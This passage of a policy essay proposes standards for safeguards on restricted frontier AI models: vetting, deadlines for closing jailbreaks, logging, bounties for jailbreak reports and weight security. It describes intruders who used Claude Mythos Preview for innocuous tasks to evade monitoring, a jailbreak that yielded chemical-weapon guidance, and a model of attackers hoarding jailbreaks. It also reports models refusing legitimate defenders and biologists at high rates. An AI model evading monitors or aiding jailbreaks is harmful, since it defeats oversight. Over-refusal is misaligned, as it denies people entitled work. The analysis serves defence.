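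Mythos 5 meets that condition. At launch, Anthropic gave it to the US government, approved biology researchers and partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, if given suitable tools and access, find new security flaws in many hardened systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human help. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Withholding the names may keep thieves from targeting these testers, but it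 also prevents outsiders from judging whether OpenAI chose well.

### How OpenAI vets users

OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, while Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a client's systems and research into new flaws. OpenAI lets adults apply for Blue as individuals but generally accepts only businesses for Red. It weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to security more widely. Access to the GPT-6 Cyber model requires separate approval and a verified security setup. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee access to either level or to the model.

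For business customers, OpenAI may verify the organisation rather than each person. The customer's administrators then decide which employees get access, so OpenAI may never check a dishonest employee.

An attacker would gain far more from a misused Red account than from a misused Blue one. In OpenAI's own tests of advanced tasks, such as combining several flaws into one attack, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests, according to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and Daybreak Blue 2%. Someone who stole a Blue account would have gained almost nothing on these tasks, while someone who stole access to GPT-5.6-Cyber would not have needed a jailbreak. Checking Red applicants much more strictly therefore makes sense.

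### When somebody misuses a vetted account

Vetting checks the applicant, but someone else may end up using the account. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, through a contractor's access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems (TechRadar, *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*). In August, Anthropic locked some users out of their Claude accounts because malware had compromised their login sessions (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*).

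The number of vetted accounts matters as much as the quality of the vetting. If 500 organisations each have 20 approved users, and criminals take over one in 1,000 of those 10,000 accounts each year, ten attackers a year get the full ability. Their campaign bypass probability is 100% until the developer notices. To reduce that to one attacker a year, the developer would have to make takeovers ten times rarer or approve a tenth as many users.

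Unauthorized use can be hard to notice. The people who gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview gave it only simple tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic would not notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A monitor that looks only for harmful requests would have missed them. For restricted models, developers also need to watch for signs that the wrong person is using an account, such as a new device or a sudden change in working hours.

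OpenAI makes approved users agree to a policy against cyber abuse and bars them from sharing or selling access, but its guide to Daybreak sets no deadline for cutting off a misused account. A standard could set one, and could also require the developer to review everything the account did and tell the organisation concerned. The same duties should apply to companies that build restricted models into services for their own clients, which OpenAI now allows some partners to do. These partners keep control of the model, but they also decide whose requests to pass on to it.

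### The burden on legitimate users

Researchers and security staff can reasonably object that these controls fall mainly on them. Leading models have been refusing requests from many cyber defenders at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use the model for their work.

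Most of this burden comes from blocking everyone, and vetting reduces it for approved users. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards. The stronger complaint is that some people cannot get approval. An independent security researcher generally cannot apply for Daybreak Red, however skilled, and a small laboratory may have nobody to handle the paperwork. If a standard requires vetting, it should also require developers to decide on applications within a fixed time, explain refusals, allow appeals and publish how many applicants of each kind they reject. These rules would add costs, but without them a developer could meet the standard by approving only its largest customers.

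### Deadlines for detection and repair

Vetting doesn't help against an attacker who jailbreaks the public model, so the developer has to notice the bypass, judge how serious it is and close it. A standard can put a time limit on each step.

OpenAI has already published such limits for its own research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying behaviour by a model. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. These limits cover training and evaluation inside the company, where a pause inconveniences only its own researchers. Applying them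 to customers would interrupt many innocent users, so a standard might reserve half-hour limits for restricted accounts and the most serious subjects.

A standard should require containment within 24 hours, by suspending the accounts involved or sending all requests on the subject to a weaker model, and allow longer for a lasting repair. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic took about two weeks to review the reported technique and train a new classifier. A rule that demanded a finished classifier in 24 hours would encourage hasty patches that block only one wording.

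### What a 24-hour limit changes

An example with invented figures shows how much the deadline matters. Suppose ten new attackers start using a universal jailbreak every day until the developer closes it. Those who want help with a cyberattack get it within hours. Those who want help with a biological weapon need ten days, because they have to try each step in a laboratory and come back with questions. The table shows how many get all the help they need if the developer closes the jailbreak 24 hours or 30 days after detecting it.

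| Days until detection | Cyber, closed in 24 hours | Cyber, closed in 30 days | Biology, closed in 24 hours | Biology, closed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| 5 | 60 | 350 | 0 | 250 |
| 20 | 210 | 500 | 110 | 400 |
| 60 | 610 | 900 | 510 | 800 |

If each completed biology campaign adds a one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster, 200 of them add 0.002 expected disasters. A single jailbreak that the developer detected at once but took 30 days to close would therefore use up the whole yearly budget from the earlier three-tier example. If the developer had to close jailbreaks within 24 hours of detecting them, nobody would complete a campaign as long as detection took no more than nine days.

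The shorter limit prevents 97% of the completed cyber campaigns if detection is immediate, but only 32% if detection takes 60 days. A standard that limits repair time but not detection time would therefore fail to prevent most of the harm from jailbreaks that stay hidden.

The example also assumes a steady flow of attackers. If the jailbreak spread online and the number of new users a day doubled every week, about 1,900 people would start using it in the first 30 days instead of 300. A 24-hour limit does less against experts, who may know in advance what to ask and could collect every answer on the first day. Limiting how many sensitive questions an account can ask per day would slow them down.

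### The records a developer needs

Developers can find hidden jailbreaks only if they keep records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that detection depends on comparing activity across time and accounts, so the company began storing all traffic for 30 days with Fable 5. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic changed the policy less than three months later. It still monitors automatically, but customers can keep the stored data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI has announced a system that checks for misuse without retaining customers' prompts or the model's answers.

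Both compromises protect confidential work, but they make deadlines harder to enforce. If a company's own employee is the attacker, an investigation might depend on records the company holds. If a developer deletes records after 30 days and discovers a jailbreak 60 days after its first use, the jailbreak will look only 30 days old. A standard could require developers to keep flagged conversations for longer, perhaps a year, and delete the rest on schedule. It could also require customers who keep their own records to provide the relevant ones within a day of a serious alert.

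### Reports from outsiders

Developers learn of many jailbreaks from outside researchers, who need a safe way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

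Even the existing routes for reporting jailbreaks can deter people. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bounty programmes that researchers must be admitted to. Participants must sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher whose technique also works on another company's model may not be allowed to warn that company. Anyone who tests without permission risks breaking the company's usage rules. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone report without signing a non-disclosure agreement and tell other affected companies, but it pays nothing.

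OpenAI, by contrast, pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional flaws in its software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could do far more damage than most software flaws, so rewards for finding one should be at least comparable. If the rewards are too low, researchers might sell their jailbreaks to criminals.

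Reporting channels also affect whether repair deadlines work. If nobody can tell when a jailbreak was first used, the deadline should run from when a report reaches a published address, so that a company can't delay it by leaving its inbox unread. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that developers may avoid recording risks because the records could help people sue them. A regulator could weaken that incentive by penalising companies that leave serious reports unanswered.

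For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, tell every affected developer and the government at the same time, and keep the details confidential long enough to allow a fix. It would then publish how long each developer took to fix the flaw. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers at several American universities released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI models to the software-flaw centre. A clearinghouse would need strong security because its collection of working jailbreaks for many models would be a tempting target for thieves. Still, published repair times from an independent body would be much better evidence than a developer's account of its own speed.

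### Jailbreaks that attackers save for later

Fast detection and good reporting work only on jailbreaks that someone uses or finds independently. An attacker who discovers a strong jailbreak might save it for a more capable model. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of this choice. Suppose the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months, and the value of using it grows by its original amount every τ months, the time in which model capabilities double. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then:

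(1 + Δ/τ) × 2^(−Δ/h)

The first factor rises as models improve, and the second falls as developers fix things. The value is highest when the attacker waits h/ln 2 − τ months, or acts immediately if that number is negative.

The essay uses a doubling time of about 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. If an unused jailbreak has a half-life of a year, the attacker's best wait is about 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value. With a half-life of six months, the best wait is a little over four months. If the half-life is below about three months, waiting no longer increases the expected value.

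Some real attackers need money now, and others can use a jailbreak sparingly without losing it. The assumption about value is also only a guess, by the essay's own account. The model is still useful because it shows what a developer can do about hoarding. Changing classifiers often, searching for whole families of jailbreaks and sharing findings with other companies all shorten the half-life of unreported techniques. Attackers then have more reason to use them on today's weaker models, where they do less harm and the developer may notice.

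Hoarding also makes a lack of detected misuse hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of its cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, except one in which someone illicitly used a model's output to train another. The safeguards may have worked, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about nine weeks of that period, the report describes selected cases, and attackers who were waiting or went unnoticed would not appear in it. Months without detected misuse are therefore weak evidence that a model resists skilled attackers, and even weaker grounds for relaxing the safeguards on the next model, because saved jailbreaks are most valuable when that model is released. Developers should have their largest response teams on duty in the weeks after a launch.

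### Weight security

None of these measures works against someone who has stolen the weights, because the thief needs no account, leaves no records with the developer and has a copy that the developer's later repairs don't affect. For state programmes, theft may also be easier than a long campaign against the safeguards.

A developer that reports only its bypass rate can give a very misleading picture of the risk. Suppose a state has a 2% chance of getting the withheld help through a jailbreak and an independent 30% chance of stealing the weights. Its chance of succeeding by at least one route is about 31.4%. Halving the chance of a jailbreak lowers that total only to about 30.7%, while halving the chance of theft lowers it to about 16.7%.

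In August, OpenAI paused internal activities involving its Astra model that did not yet meet stricter requirements, including better protection and encryption of the model's weights. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also lists encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Encryption protects stored copies, but a developer usually has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so it also needs to control which staff and machines can access them.

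A standard should reject any claim that safeguards work against a state unless the developer shows that its weights are secure against operations at the matching level of RAND's scale. A developer that can't show this could still claim that its safeguards work against novices and specialists, provided its security is good enough to stop them from stealing the model.

### When not to release

A developer should not offer a capability to the public if attackers in a named tier can defeat the safeguards and could then cause a catastrophe before the developer responded. Applying this rule requires evidence on each point. Expert testing can show whether those attackers can defeat the safeguards, uplift estimates can show how much harm could follow, and records of past repairs can show how quickly the developer would respond.

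OpenAI's handling of Astra is a partial precedent. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities and slowed development until it had suitable safeguards, as its own policy required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, it judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Its evidence included a set of cyber jailbreak tests in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result doesn't show whether a specialist with six weeks would get through the model's refusals and its other safeguards, and outsiders still can't tell which attackers OpenAI thought it had stopped.

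The rule should be stricter for biology than for cybersecurity. Vetted defenders can use a restricted cyber model to find and patch flaws before attackers get similar tools, so a staged release can make a later public one safer. Vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop than software patches. Anthropic assessed that Fable 5 could give a malicious biologist abilities available nowhere else, and it blocked nearly all of biology at launch to avoid delaying the model by weeks or months. A broad block is easier to defend than a narrow one, because an attacker can't get through by disguising a dangerous question as ordinary research. But the block is still a classifier, and if expert testers could reliably get past it, a delay of a few months would be well worth it to avoid even a slight chance of a pandemic.

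The rule should be strictest when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer should assume a campaign bypass probability of 100% for every attacker tier with the hardware to run the model, and publish only if the most capable of those attackers could not use the unprotected model to cause a catastrophe.
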